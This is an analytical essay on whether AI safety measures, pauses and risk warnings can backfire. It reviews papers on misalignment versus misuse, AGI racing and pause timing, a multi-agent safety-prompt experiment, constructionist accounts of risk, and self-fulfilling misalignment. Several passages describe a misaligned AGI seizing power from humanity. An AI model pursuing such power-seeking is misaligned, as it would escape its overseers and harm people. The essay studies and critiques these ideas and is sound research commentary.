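Cappelen and colleagues start from the assumption that AI threatens humanity's existence. Their premise of *certain failure* is a stronger claim than many people who warn about AI would make. The argument is irrelevant to a reader who thinks advanced AI will never fail badly, just as there would be no reason to refuse chalk to a climber who couldn't fall.

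The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't produce stronger burglars. So anyone who uses the argument against a particular AI safety technique has to show that the technique helps the system grow more powerful before it fails. A pause in development, for instance, is closer to holding a system's power where it is than to helping it grow. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view.

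### Three replies to the argument

*Optimists* deny that failure is certain. Making accidents rarer is not enough, because if the first accident comes later, a more powerful system will cause it. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it will:

- *Bottlenecking*: every safety measure passes through fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off-switches, and there is a limit to how reliable these can be.
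- *Perfection barrier*: safety takes precision and destruction doesn't. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.
- *Equilibrium fluctuation*: even if AI helps to improve safety as fast as it becomes more dangerous, the balance will wobble, and one brief lapse with a very powerful system could be disastrous.

These are good reasons to think the chance of failure won't reach zero, but they don't show that failure is certain. If the chance is somewhere in between, whether safety measures help depends on the numbers.

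There may also be a limit to how much worse things can get. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse, and chalk gives her a little more time. Cappelen and colleagues accept this for the climber but suspect that AI has no such limit, since a sufficiently powerful system could do worse than kill everyone.

*Holists* reply that the first failure isn't all that matters. One version of this reply is that people might learn from a serious failure how to prevent the next one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This misses the holist's point that a lesson from one climb can change the next. Their other answer, that people and institutions may apply lessons too slowly to keep up with AI, is more convincing. They could add that people might learn nearly as much from a small early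 failure as from a large one, with much less harm.

Another version of holism is that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this is a gamble, because we can imagine a harm comparable to each great benefit that a very powerful system might bring.

In the most interesting version, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill fifteen times as many people as it would have otherwise, but you should obviously save the village anyway, and Cappelen and colleagues agree. They classify holism as an objection to the *comparison* premise, but this case undermines the *getting worse* premise instead, because saving the village makes the first disaster worse and the overall outcome better.

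They answer that AI differs from the terrorist case. Nobody can be sure that the final catastrophe will come whatever we do, because a superintelligent system might ignore us, as we mostly ignore ants. Safety measures might also make the catastrophe come sooner, if AI that seems safe attracts more funding. Both points are reasonable, but if very powerful systems might ignore people, it is less clear that a failure by a more powerful system is worse.

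*Mitigators* accept that AI will fail and want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation relies on the same fallible people and devices, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. Mitigation may also delay the first failure, in which case the original argument applies to it too.

Cappelen and colleagues make an important exception. If someone fixed handles to the rock, the climber would get higher, but she could also grab a handle on the way down. They say this could be a great idea, because the fall might do less harm even from a greater height. Whether a safety technique helps therefore depends largely on whether it is more like chalk or more like a handle. They don't settle which it is, and they note that real techniques often mix the strategies.

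### When does a safer system do more harm?

If failure is possible but not certain, we can compare expected harm, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the damage it would do. The numbers in this example are invented.

Without a certain safety technique, developers build a weak system, which has a 0.20 chance of failing and would do 10 units of harm if it did. With the technique, they feel safe enough to build a stronger one. Its chance of failing is only 0.05, but a failure would do 100 units of harm:

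0.20 × 10 = 2

0.05 × 100 = 5

The technique made failure four times less likely and still raised expected harm from 2 to 5, because it also led developers to build something ten times as destructive. To break even, failure would have to become ten times less likely too, which means a probability of 0.02:

0.02 × 100 = 2

If the next system could do 1,000 units of harm, the break-even probability would fall to 0.002. The perfection barrier matters because each increase in power requires a matching improvement in reliability, and such improvements may get harder to achieve.

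Now suppose that neither system can fail. Expected harm is then zero with or without the technique, however destructive a failure would have been, so the technique has no hazard to amplify.

The example also assumes that developers would have stuck with the weak system if they hadn't had the technique. Perhaps they would have built the strong one regardless, to keep up with competitors. If its chance of failure without the technique was 0.20, the comparison looks very different:

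| What developers build | Chance of failure | Harm if it fails | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system, no technique | 0.20 | 10 | 2 |
| Strong system, with technique | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Strong system, no technique | 0.20 | 100 | 20 |

Compared with the last row, the technique cuts expected harm from 20 to 5. If we aren't sure what developers would have done, we can average the two cases without the technique. If *q* is the chance that they would have built the strong system anyway, expected harm without the technique is 2 + 18*q*, which equals 5 when *q* is one in six. So with these numbers the technique is worth having if *q* is more than one in six.

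A company's records could help show whether a safety technique enabled a model's release. If the company had held the model back until the technique worked, the technique would have enabled the release, and the chalk comparison would fit. It would be hard to blame the technique if the company had set the release date before anyone knew whether the technique worked.

### Exchanging misalignment for misuse

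Researchers call an AI system *aligned* if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Alignment is the main remedy AI companies propose for the danger that a very capable system will pursue its own goals. But a system that reliably does what people want will also help people who want to do something terrible. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual work.

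They think that a misaligned AGI might well try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. To carry out a plan with AGI, a would-be dictator would need a system that followed his instructions. Alignment would then make a takeover by AGI less likely but a dictatorship more likely.

Some philosophers doubt the first half of this. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power is usually no more useful for achieving a goal than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than its opponents. They add that a system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, could always use more resources, unlike one trying to have fun tonight.

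If Sharadin is right and misaligned AGI would be fairly harmless, the danger of misuse remains. Alignment would then add a hazard without removing a serious one, so the case for it would look weaker than if misaligned AGI were deadly. Anyone who argues that alignment is a mistake because of the danger of misuse therefore still needs a separate estimate of how dangerous misaligned systems would be.

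Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't draw that conclusion. They argue that alignment need not, in principle, increase misuse, although many current techniques plausibly do, and that the size of the trade-off is an empirical question. They recommend combining alignment with other protections, such as methods for controlling AI systems and, above all, good governance. This seems right, because a remedy that exposes people to a second hazard may still be worth adopting if something else can reduce that hazard.

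### Racing to get there first

Some politicians and company leaders fear that an authoritarian state will develop AGI first and use it to dominate everyone else. Their remedy is for their own country to develop it faster. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in no country's interest, even if AGI is coming soon and would give its owner a decisive advantage.

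Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that one country's decision can influence the other's. If America races because it fears that China will, China may race in response. The remedy would then increase the hazard it was meant to prevent, that a determined rival wins the race. Racing could also add new hazards, such as a preventive war started by a country that expects to lose the race.

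One argument for racing is that it helps safety research, because researchers learn more about how to control powerful systems by studying them, and advanced AI might do some of the research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing would make that research less likely to succeed, since countries in a race put speed ahead of caution. Both effects could occur at once if researchers had more powerful systems to study but less time to study each one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the claim that racing is self-defeating remains an argument about incentives. The argument is fairly strong, but it depends on how rivals would respond, which is hard to predict.

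### An experiment in sixteen languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports experiments on whether a safety measure can backfire. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, has seen patients learn to talk fluently about remorse without changing their behaviour. The experiments tested for something similar in AI.

Each simulation placed ten AI agents, with different names and personalities, in a residential facility run by an authority figure. Over 15 turns of conversation, the events escalated from social friction to sexual coercion, punishment of anyone who resisted, and enforced silence. Fukui gave zero, two, five, eight or ten of the agents an additional instruction to refuse to take part in coercion and to protect vulnerable people. He ran each version 15 times in English and 15 times in Japanese, for 150 runs in total.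 All the agents used Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B.

Fukui scored each group of agents by counting the messages that contained sexual words, adding those that contained private thoughts (marked by brackets or asterisks), and subtracting those that contained protective words. A high score was supposed to indicate "collective pathology".

In English, the score was 1.84 standard deviations lower when all ten agents had the safety instruction than when none did, which is a very large effect. In Japanese it was 0.77 standard deviations higher, a result that Fukui calls *alignment backfire*. This effect is much less certain than the English one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.92.

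Some groups in the experiment had no safety instruction, which provides the comparison that a causal claim needs. But the score is a weak measure of harm, because private thoughts aren't harmful and an agent who refuses a sexual demand may use the same words as one who makes it. The instruction seems to have helped on a more direct measure. When the authority figure imposed silence, Japanese-speaking agents refused 74% of the time if they all had the instruction and 52% if none did.

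Fukui's explanation is that the Japanese agents protected people ineffectively. About 89% of their protective messages were appeals to group harmony, like "let's all protect each other", and few confronted the person responsible. This is a plausible criticism of the agents, but the proportion was the same without the safety instruction, so the instruction didn't cause their preference for group appeals. Fukui argues that it amplified an existing tendency by producing more such messages.

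A larger study of 1,174 runs covered 16 languages. The score fell in eight and rose in the other eight, with the biggest increases in Dutch, Italian and French. The difference between the two groups of languages came entirely from private thoughts. The groups did not differ significantly in how the instruction changed sexual or protective language, and the overall upward trend in the group where the score rose was not statistically significant.

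Fukui also reports that the instruction increased "dissociation", a gap between what agents say and what they do, in 15 of the 16 languages. But the dissociation score adds protective messages to private thoughts and subtracts sexual messages. The score would rise if agents spoke up for victims more and used sexual language less, so the increase is partly what we would expect if the instruction worked perfectly.

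In a further study, Fukui tried to correct the problem by telling agents to address people by name. In Japanese, the pathology score was slightly higher than with the ordinary safety instruction, though the difference could easily have been chance. Fukui also repeated the main comparison with two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. The safety instruction lowered the score in English for both, although the effect was statistically clear only for GPT-4o-mini. Neither model showed the backfire in Japanese. In the abstract, Fukui describes all four studies as preregistered, with predictions recorded in advance, but the methods section calls the study that found the backfire exploratory.

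The experiments are good evidence that developers shouldn't assume a safety instruction tested in English will work the same way in another language, but weak evidence that safety instructions make AI agents behave worse. They tested only an instruction added to a finished model, so they can't show whether the training companies use to make models safer has the same effect.

### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

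People who warn about AI often propose a pause, and critics reply that a pause could increase the danger. Two mathematical models by the economist Li Gan show how both sides could be right. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates two sources of danger. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a certain capability in use. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard keeps building up every month the current model stays in use.

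The benefit of a pause is that safety researchers can keep working, and what they learn protects every later model. In Gan's model, a month of pause is worthwhile if this protection outweighs the extra month of exposure:

value of a month = (monthly rate at which research reduces later hazard × total hazard still ahead) − state hazard of the current model

Gan's main scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later, when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. If nobody slows down, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Safety research reduces the hazard ahead at a rate of 0.086 a month, which compounds to a cut of 8.3% over a full month, and the first model has a state hazard of only 0.002 a month:

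0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

An early month of pause therefore removes about 0.117 from a total hazard of 1.386. A later month removes less, because the current model is by then more dangerous to keep in use and there is less hazard left to prevent. If safety research continues at its usual rate during the pause, pausing starts to increase the total hazard just before month 16, and it does so only because the model that developers have already built is dangerous.

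If safety research teaches nobody anything and nothing else changes during a pause, the pause only adds exposure. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing, so the developer moves faster afterwards and spends less time at the most dangerous levels. Under that assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even with no safety learning, while one that starts after about month 13 raises it. This result depends on step hazard growing only in proportion to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, catching up after a pause could cancel the benefit. A permanent limit on the computing power used for capability research, in the version Gan tests, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points if safety research is useless, because people spend longer with dangerous models.

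None of these figures is an estimate of the real danger. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Gan also followed the group's judgement in setting the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. So the model can't be evidence that early pauses work. It does show how the effect of a pause depends on its timing, the danger of models already in use and how much researchers learn.

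The effect of a pause also depends on what rivals do during it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a companion model with three competing companies. In the model, a rule that made all of them slow down would stretch the same 18 months of development to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one company slowed to that pace, the others would slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit would disappear. A critic may therefore be right that a pause by one company achieves little, but this is not an argument against a pause that binds every company.

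The effect of safety research is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and without that figure a regulator can't tell when it becomes too late to pause.

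## In what sense can experts construct a risk?

Experts who warn of a danger also name it, choose how to measure it and decide which cases count. According to the constructivist version of the claim, this work creates the risk as a social object. In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) asked whether claims of this kind mean that people constructed the thing itself or only the idea of it.

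### The idea and the thing

Hacking, a philosopher of science, found books in a library catalogue on the social construction of subjects from authorship to Zulu nationalism, including danger, illness and women refugees. The book on women refugees seems odd at first, because violence and threats drive women from their homes, and these are obviously social events.

Its author, Moussa, was instead writing about "woman refugee" as a classification in Canada. Legislators, social workers, lawyers, activists and the women themselves had built that category, and they could have built a different one. A woman officials place in it can stay, while one they leave out may face deportation or go into hiding. A woman may also change how she lives to fit the category, which is a separate effect. But how the category was built doesn't show whether she was in danger at home.

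Something can be constructed and still be real. Rent exists only because people have landlords and leases, but as Hacking points out, a tenant who owes $850 on the first of the month owes it whether or not he believes rent is socially constructed.

The word "risk" makes Hacking's question easy to miss, because people use it both for a hazard and for a way of classifying and managing hazards. For example, software that screens job applicants is "high-risk" under the European Union's AI Act because legislators put recruitment on a list. If they took recruitment off the list, the software would still reject the same applicants. The EU did create the category of high-risk AI, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it created the unfair rejections, or that there aren't any.

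Hacking's longest example is child abuse. Doctors in Denver began to use the term around 1960, and it reached the public through a meeting of the American Medical Association in 1961. Adults had hurt children long before this category existed, and Victorian reformers had campaigned against "cruelty to children". But the reformers thought of cruelty as something that poor people did, didn't regard a cruel parent as ill, and dealt with sexual offences under other headings. The new category was medical, covered every social class, and came with a vocabulary of "children at risk".

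Therapists, police officers and campaigners also built up the category of satanic ritual abuse, the alleged abuse of children by secret cults, which alarmed many Americans in the 1980s. Hacking concludes that there have been a great many real cases of child abuse but very little evidence of the satanic kind. Investigators had to look for victims to learn this, because both categories have a history of experts, campaigns and press coverage, and studying how they arose would not have revealed the difference.

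### What the main accounts claim

In *Constructing Social Problems* (1977), the sociologists Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse defined social problems as the activities of people who make claims about "putative" conditions, meaning conditions they allege to exist. Schneider, in *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems*, quotes their examples of claims-making, which include filing lawsuits, calling press conferences, publishing exposés and organising boycotts. By this definition, a river becomes a social problem when somebody complains about it, whether or not it is actually polluted. Spector and Kitsuse were marking out a subject for sociologists to study. They wanted to know whether a claim was *viable*, meaning that it survived and won support, and they left its truth to others.

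In a 1992 essay on what he called *risk objects*, Stephen Hilgartner argued that to define a risk, people need an object to hold responsible, a harm, and a causal link between the two. Suppose a driver dies when his car hits a tree. The risk object could be the whisky he drank, the steering column that crushed his chest, or the tree planted too close to the road. All three may have contributed to his death. But a campaigner who persuades regulators to look at steering columns instead of whisky has changed who must pay for the remedy. Her success is a social fact, though it doesn't settle whether steering columns crush drivers' chests, which is a question for engineers.

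The same choice arises with AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a trade-off between misalignment and misuse. This is partly a choice of risk object, because people could blame a seizure of power on an AI system that pursued its own goals or on a dictator whose system obeyed him.

The political scientist Carol Bacchi starts from the remedy and asks what problem it implies. If a government offers women training courses so that more of them will reach senior jobs, the policy implies that the problem is women's lack of training rather than, say, discrimination by employers. In AI policy, funding alignment research implies that the problem is what AI systems try to do, while a pause implies that it is how fast companies build them.

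Sometimes people keep a remedy and redefine the problem it is supposed to solve. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* describes this happening with Coronamelder, the Dutch contact-tracing app for COVID-19. Of all the constructivist accounts, this comes closest to the phrase "the remedy creates the risk", because officials fitted the problem to the tool they had. But they hadn't created the virus, and the shifting definitions were not evidence of how many people it would kill.

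The fourth account comes from international relations. In 1998 Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out a theory of *securitisation*, in which a politician who calls something a threat to a nation's survival is asking to take measures that the normal rules wouldn't allow. If her audience accepts the threat, it becomes a security issue. If the audience refuses, her attempt, which they call a securitising move, has failed. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives a current example: American officials describe Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, but it is unclear whether European companies, politicians and voters will agree, because many of them have commercial interests in that hardware and good experiences of Chinese technology.

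Warnings of human extinction are an obvious candidate for securitisation. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The president of the European Commission repeated this warning to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). This was a securitising move, but in the Copenhagen School's sense it would have succeeded only if it had led her audience to accept exceptional measures.

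Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde state explicitly that people can securitise something that poses no real threat to anyone's survival. A society can also face a deadly threat that nobody manages to securitise. None of the four accounts includes a way to find out how dangerous something is.

### Strict and contextual constructionism

Constructionists disagree about what to say about the hazard itself. The most extreme position is that no hazard exists apart from people's descriptions of it.

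The best argument for this is that nobody can examine a hazard without describing it. Before a doctor calls a tumour dangerous, she has to decide what counts as a tumour, what counts as harm, and how many years to wait for the harm to appear. She might check her judgement against death records, but those depend on what other doctors chose to write. Every check on a description therefore seems to rely on another description.

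All of that is true, and it is a good reason to examine how people produce their figures. But it shows only that people need concepts to say how large a hazard is, not that a hazard can kill only if someone has a concept of it. Smokers died of lung cancer before anyone had connected smoking to the disease. Hacking had trouble finding people who believe that everything is constructed. He notes that the philosopher John Searle argued vehemently against the idea without naming anyone who held it, and that Sally Haslanger could cite only two pages of one author.

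*Strict* constructionism in sociology is usually more modest. Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, defends it as a form of agnosticism, in which the sociologist neither affirms nor denies that the alleged condition exists. Spector and Kitsuse distinguished studying organised crime, which means investigating gangs, from studying organised crime as a social problem, which means investigating the people who complain about gangs. Schneider does not doubt that harmful conditions exist, and he notes that many have lasted a long time without public complaint.

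This agnosticism has advantages. A sociologist isn't a toxicologist and has no special authority to tell people what to worry about. If she sets aside the question of who is right, she can study both sides of a dispute in the same way, which is especially useful when experts disagree, as they do about AI.

A strict constructionist can never conclude that a risk was exaggerated or invented, because that would require comparing what people claimed with the actual danger, which strict constructionism rules out. Critics of a warning tend to overlook that strict constructionism therefore cannot support an argument that the danger is smaller than people think.

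*Contextual* constructionists do make that comparison. They hold that a hazard may be real while its ranking and its ownership (which profession or agency takes charge of it) are social. Puddephatt (2021), in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?*, summarises the sociologist Joel Best's case. Best thought that no analyst could be completely strict, because every analyst has to assume something about the world. He also thought that evidence about conditions helps explain why people make their claims, and sometimes shows that those claims are badly wrong.

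The history of child abuse is a good argument for Best's approach. Hacking quotes a writer who observed in 1990 that poverty harmed and killed far more children in Britain and the United States than sexual abuse or battering did. That year, an American presidential panel called child abuse a "national emergency". Public money for poor families with small children had been falling every year since 1981. Hacking explains that early campaigners presented abuse as equally common in all classes so that it wouldn't look like a cause for liberal reformers only. Someone can accept that politics helped give abuse priority over poverty without doubting that abused children were really injured. But they need to know roughly how many children poverty and abuse each harm, and a strict constructionist wouldn't let them use those figures.

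Schneider rejects the contextual approach as the kind of compromise that Spector and Kitsuse set out to avoid. The complaint is fair if the aim is to give sociologists a subject of their own. But the contextual approach is much more useful to someone who has to decide how seriously to take a warning, provided she has good evidence about the conditions.

### The problem of ontological gerrymandering

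In 1985 Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch argued that constructionists often relied on facts about conditions that they hadn't established. They accused these sociologists of *ontological gerrymandering*, which meant drawing the boundary between fixed facts and mere claims wherever it suited their argument, much as politicians draw voting districts to suit themselves.

The argument they had in mind runs roughly like this:

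1. People's attitudes to some condition changed over a certain period.
2. The condition itself stayed the same.
3. So the condition can't explain the change in attitudes.
4. So something social must explain it, such as a campaign or a profession's interests.

The sociologist treats everybody else's statements about the condition as claims that need explaining. But step 2 is also a statement about the condition, and she presents it as fact.

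Even Spector and Kitsuse did this when they argued that attitudes to marijuana had changed while the drug had not, so the change must have been social. Looking back on the 1985 paper, Woolgar concedes that this example has weakened, because marijuana has probably become stronger since the 1970s as growers have improved their methods. The example shows that "the condition stayed the same" is a factual claim that can turn out to be false, though it doesn't prove that stronger marijuana caused any particular change in attitudes.

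Woolgar had made a similar objection in 1981 to sociologists who explained scientific beliefs by the interests of the scientists. They treated the science as a social product but took the interests as given. The objection also applies to a critic who says that a risk is "nothing but" a product of experts' ambitions. He has to establish those ambitions too, and be as sceptical about them as he is about tumours.

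Constructionists have given several replies. Schneider, who admits to having made the mistake in his own early work, thinks constructionists should be strict and say nothing about conditions except what the people they study say about them. In his view, the mistakes were failures to follow Spector and Kitsuse's theory and don't count against it. Best accepts that he relies on some facts about the world and thinks sociologists should get on with their research. Puddephatt goes further and says sociologists should openly make their own claims about the world and take responsibility for them.

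Woolgar says that gerrymandering is unavoidable, because nobody can doubt everything at once, and that he and Pawluch weren't simply criticizing sociologists. He recommends "strident agnosticism", which means continually asking whether things could be otherwise. *The politics of methodological reality practices of everyday life* adds that everyone gerrymanders in everyday life too.

Holding something fixed can't be a mistake in itself if everyone does it. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient's temperature has changed has to assume that the thermometer hasn't. Her assumption is reasonable if someone has checked the thermometer, and she can check it herself if anyone doubts it. Likewise, sociologists may treat a condition as fixed if they have evidence that it was, and if they would accept the same evidence from the people they are studying.

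### "Concern rose while nothing changed"

If concern has risen while the hazard has stayed the same, a change in the hazard didn't cause the change in concern. People may worry too much now, or they may have worried too little before. It doesn't follow that somebody must have invented the risk, though people often use this shorter version of the same argument to dismiss a warning.

Child abuse again shows the difference. The sociologist Stephen Pfohl argued in 1977 that adults had been beating children all along and that the "discovery" of abuse was the work of medical specialists, including radiologists, who had professional reasons to pursue it. Puddephatt replies that Pfohl overlooked the X-rays, which showed lasting damage that nobody could see before. Even if Pfohl was right that the beating hadn't changed and that the specialists had something to gain, concern would still have risen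 for a good reason, because doctors had found out what the beating did.

To find out whether a concern is justified, people have to measure how large the hazard is, and not just whether it has grown:

| What the measurement shows | A possible reason for the rise in concern | Was the concern exaggerated? |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard grew | People noticed the growth | Only if concern outran the hazard |
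| The hazard was large all along | People had overlooked it | Probably not |
| The hazard was small all along | A campaign, a new test or a frightening story | Probably |
| Nobody has measured it | Any of these | Unknown |

The measurement also has to be independent of the concern. If worried neighbours call the police more often, the number of reports will rise even if no more children are being hurt. The number of thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea had the same flaw as a measure, so critics of the screening boom relied on the death rate instead.

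For catastrophic risk from AI, the argument fails at the premise that "nothing has changed", because AI systems have become far more capable since the extinction warnings of 2023. A critic may correctly reply that capability isn't the same as danger, but then needs a measurement of the danger.

He might point out that no AI catastrophe has happened. To see how little this shows, suppose that the chance of one had been 1% in each of the last three years. (The figure is only for illustration.) The chance of getting through all three years safely would have been:

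0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97

If AI had been completely safe, the chance of three quiet years would have been 1. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03, so those years are almost no evidence for safety. They are no evidence at all against the view that a catastrophe will come only from systems nobody has built yet. A disaster that would happen only once has no record comparable to the death records in Korea. Those worked because thyroid cancer kills hundreds of people every year, so a large increase in dangerous tumours would have been hard to miss.

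Without a measurement, people who issue warnings also can't cite rising concern as evidence that the danger has grown, because concern could have risen whether or not the danger had.

### What studies of AI risk discourse have found

Several recent studies examine how people talk and write about the dangers of AI. What each one examined matters because readers sometimes take such studies as evidence that the dangers are unreal.

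Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, an American executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used a computer program to record which terms appeared within 15 words of each other, then calculated which terms appeared near "safety" more often than chance would predict.

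In the EU texts, the term most closely tied to "safety" was "health", and "internal market" was also in the top five. In the American texts, the closest term was "robustness", followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the term closest to *anquan* was "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to govern different things, and that this helps explain why they find it hard to coordinate.

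Some of the differences in vocabulary have simpler explanations. The AI Act regulates products sold in the EU's internal market, so its use of the language of product regulation is unsurprising. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who uses it may mean more than an American who writes "safety". Which words occur close together is also fairly weak evidence that two governments are regulating different objects.

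Guo and Zhang also assume that governments have securitised AI, but some of their results don't fit that assumption well. The most influential terms in the EU network were "conformity assessment", "notified body" and "quality management", which are ordinary terms from product certification. If securitisation requires exceptional measures, this looks more like a government regulating AI as it regulates lifts and medical devices. Their finding is also entirely about discourse, and measuring the distances between words in the AI Act doesn't show whether advanced AI is harmless or deadly.

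*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) draws on much less material, comparing three manifesto-like texts: one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity; one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed up technology; and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. It treats each as a *sociotechnical imaginary*, the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for a shared public vision of a future that science and technology could bring about.

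MIRI's vision aims for survival, Andreessen's for growth, and DAIR's for justice. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such visions can narrow the range of policies governments consider, because each presents the future of AI as more or less settled. Their own account of the texts makes this hard to accept. They report that MIRI wants an international agreement to halt or strictly control AI, and that DAIR thinks people can reshape or refuse it, so neither treats the future as settled. A reading of three texts also doesn't show what any government did as a result, and Oldenburg and Papyshev claim only that the visions have the potential to influence policy.

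This study is also about discourse, and it calls both MIRI's warning and Andreessen's optimism imaginaries. If that label were a reason to disbelieve the warning, it would be an equally good reason to disbelieve the optimism. A reader would have to doubt both, and would be no closer to knowing which was right.

Bareis and colleagues come closer to the question of danger. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 for papers on existential risk from AI and found 233 results. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 81, all peer-reviewed, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They wanted to know how the papers defined AI and estimated probabilities and dates, and what they assumed about the rest of the world.

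They found that many papers measured AI against humans or simply assumed that it would become conscious. Some gave precise probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict. Hardly any discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI development depends on. The researchers think this makes the predicted catastrophes less plausible.

A study of discourse does bear on the danger here, though only indirectly. If a paper predicts runaway growth in AI and leaves out AI's need for chips, the omission is a good reason to trust the prediction less, but it isn't evidence that the growth won't happen. Inferring that the danger is small because people have argued badly that it is large would be a mistake much like the genetic fallacy. The papers' assumptions about consciousness matter even less, because a system could do a great deal of damage without being conscious.

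The choice of material also limits the conclusion. Bareis and colleagues excluded work that wasn't peer-reviewed because they expected the academic papers to be more rigorous. But they report that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so their sample may have missed some of the best arguments for the danger. It also leaves out everything researchers have learned about AI systems since September 2024.

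One of the 81 papers does address the danger directly. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively, because transistors are approaching physical limits and each new advance takes more research than the last. He may be wrong, but his argument is about machines rather than the people who fear them, so how fast AI has improved since he wrote it can count as evidence for or against it.

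## Can warning about a risk make it more or less likely?

People who believe a warning can act in ways that make the harm more or less likely. Some critics who say that experts "construct" a risk mean that experts' descriptions make the harm itself more likely. That is a causal claim, so supporting it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the descriptions.

### The bank and the label

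In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton illustrated the mechanism with an imaginary bank. It is 1932, and the Last National Bank is financially sound. A rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails.

A sound bank can fail this way because it has lent out most of its deposits. Suppose it owes depositors $100 million and has $20 million in cash and $85 million in good loans that borrowers will repay over many years. (The numbers are invented.) On an ordinary day the cash is more than enough. If every depositor turns up at once, the bank has to sell its loans immediately, and buyers who know it is desperate may offer only 70 cents on the dollar:

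20 + 0.7 × 85 = 79.5

The bank is now $20.5 million short, and the rumour has come true.

Merton called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. His definition, which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) quotes, begins with "a false definition of the situation", which leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. If the bank had already lent its money to a swindler, the rumour would have been correct, so it would not fit this definition, and the run would only have determined when the bank collapsed. The two cases look the same from outside the bank, so an investigator needs its accounts from before the rumour to tell them apart.

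Someone who calls a warning self-fulfilling concedes that the danger has become real. If a baseless rumour started a run that made a bank fail, a depositor who left her savings there because the rumour was baseless would lose them. The claim can show at most that the hazard was small before the warning.

The United States weakened this mechanism in the 1930s by insuring deposits. It did not have to ban rumours, because depositors who know they will get their money back have little reason to queue to withdraw it.

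Hacking was interested in how beliefs change the people they are about, rather than an institution like the bank in Merton's example. His London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* calls this the *looping effect*. When researchers classify people, the classification changes how those people live, and the researchers find that they are studying "moving targets". His lecture *Kinds of People* (2007) adds that the changed people then lead experts to change the classification. One of his cases is multiple personality in the 1980s. As therapists diagnosed it more often, patients began to show more personalities, and therapists came to expect more of them.

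Not every label has this effect. A tumour doesn't grow because a doctor calls it cancer, though the patient may start to live differently. Philosophers disagree about whether the effect occurs with conditions such as schizophrenia, which may have a biological basis that stays the same whatever patients think of the diagnosis. So anyone who says that a label has had this effect should be able to show that people changed because of it.

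Hacking thought that looping effects occur only in humans, because they require someone to be aware of a classification and identify with it. Epoché Magazine (2018) notes that other philosophers dispute this. The dispute may not matter much for AI. Developers train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, including novels, news reports and research papers about how AI systems behave, and this text could influence a model's behaviour whether or not the model is aware of anything. Researchers call the harmful version of this effect *self-fulfilling misalignment*. They can test it unusually easily, by training the same model twice and changing only what the text says about AI.

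### An experiment with stories about AI

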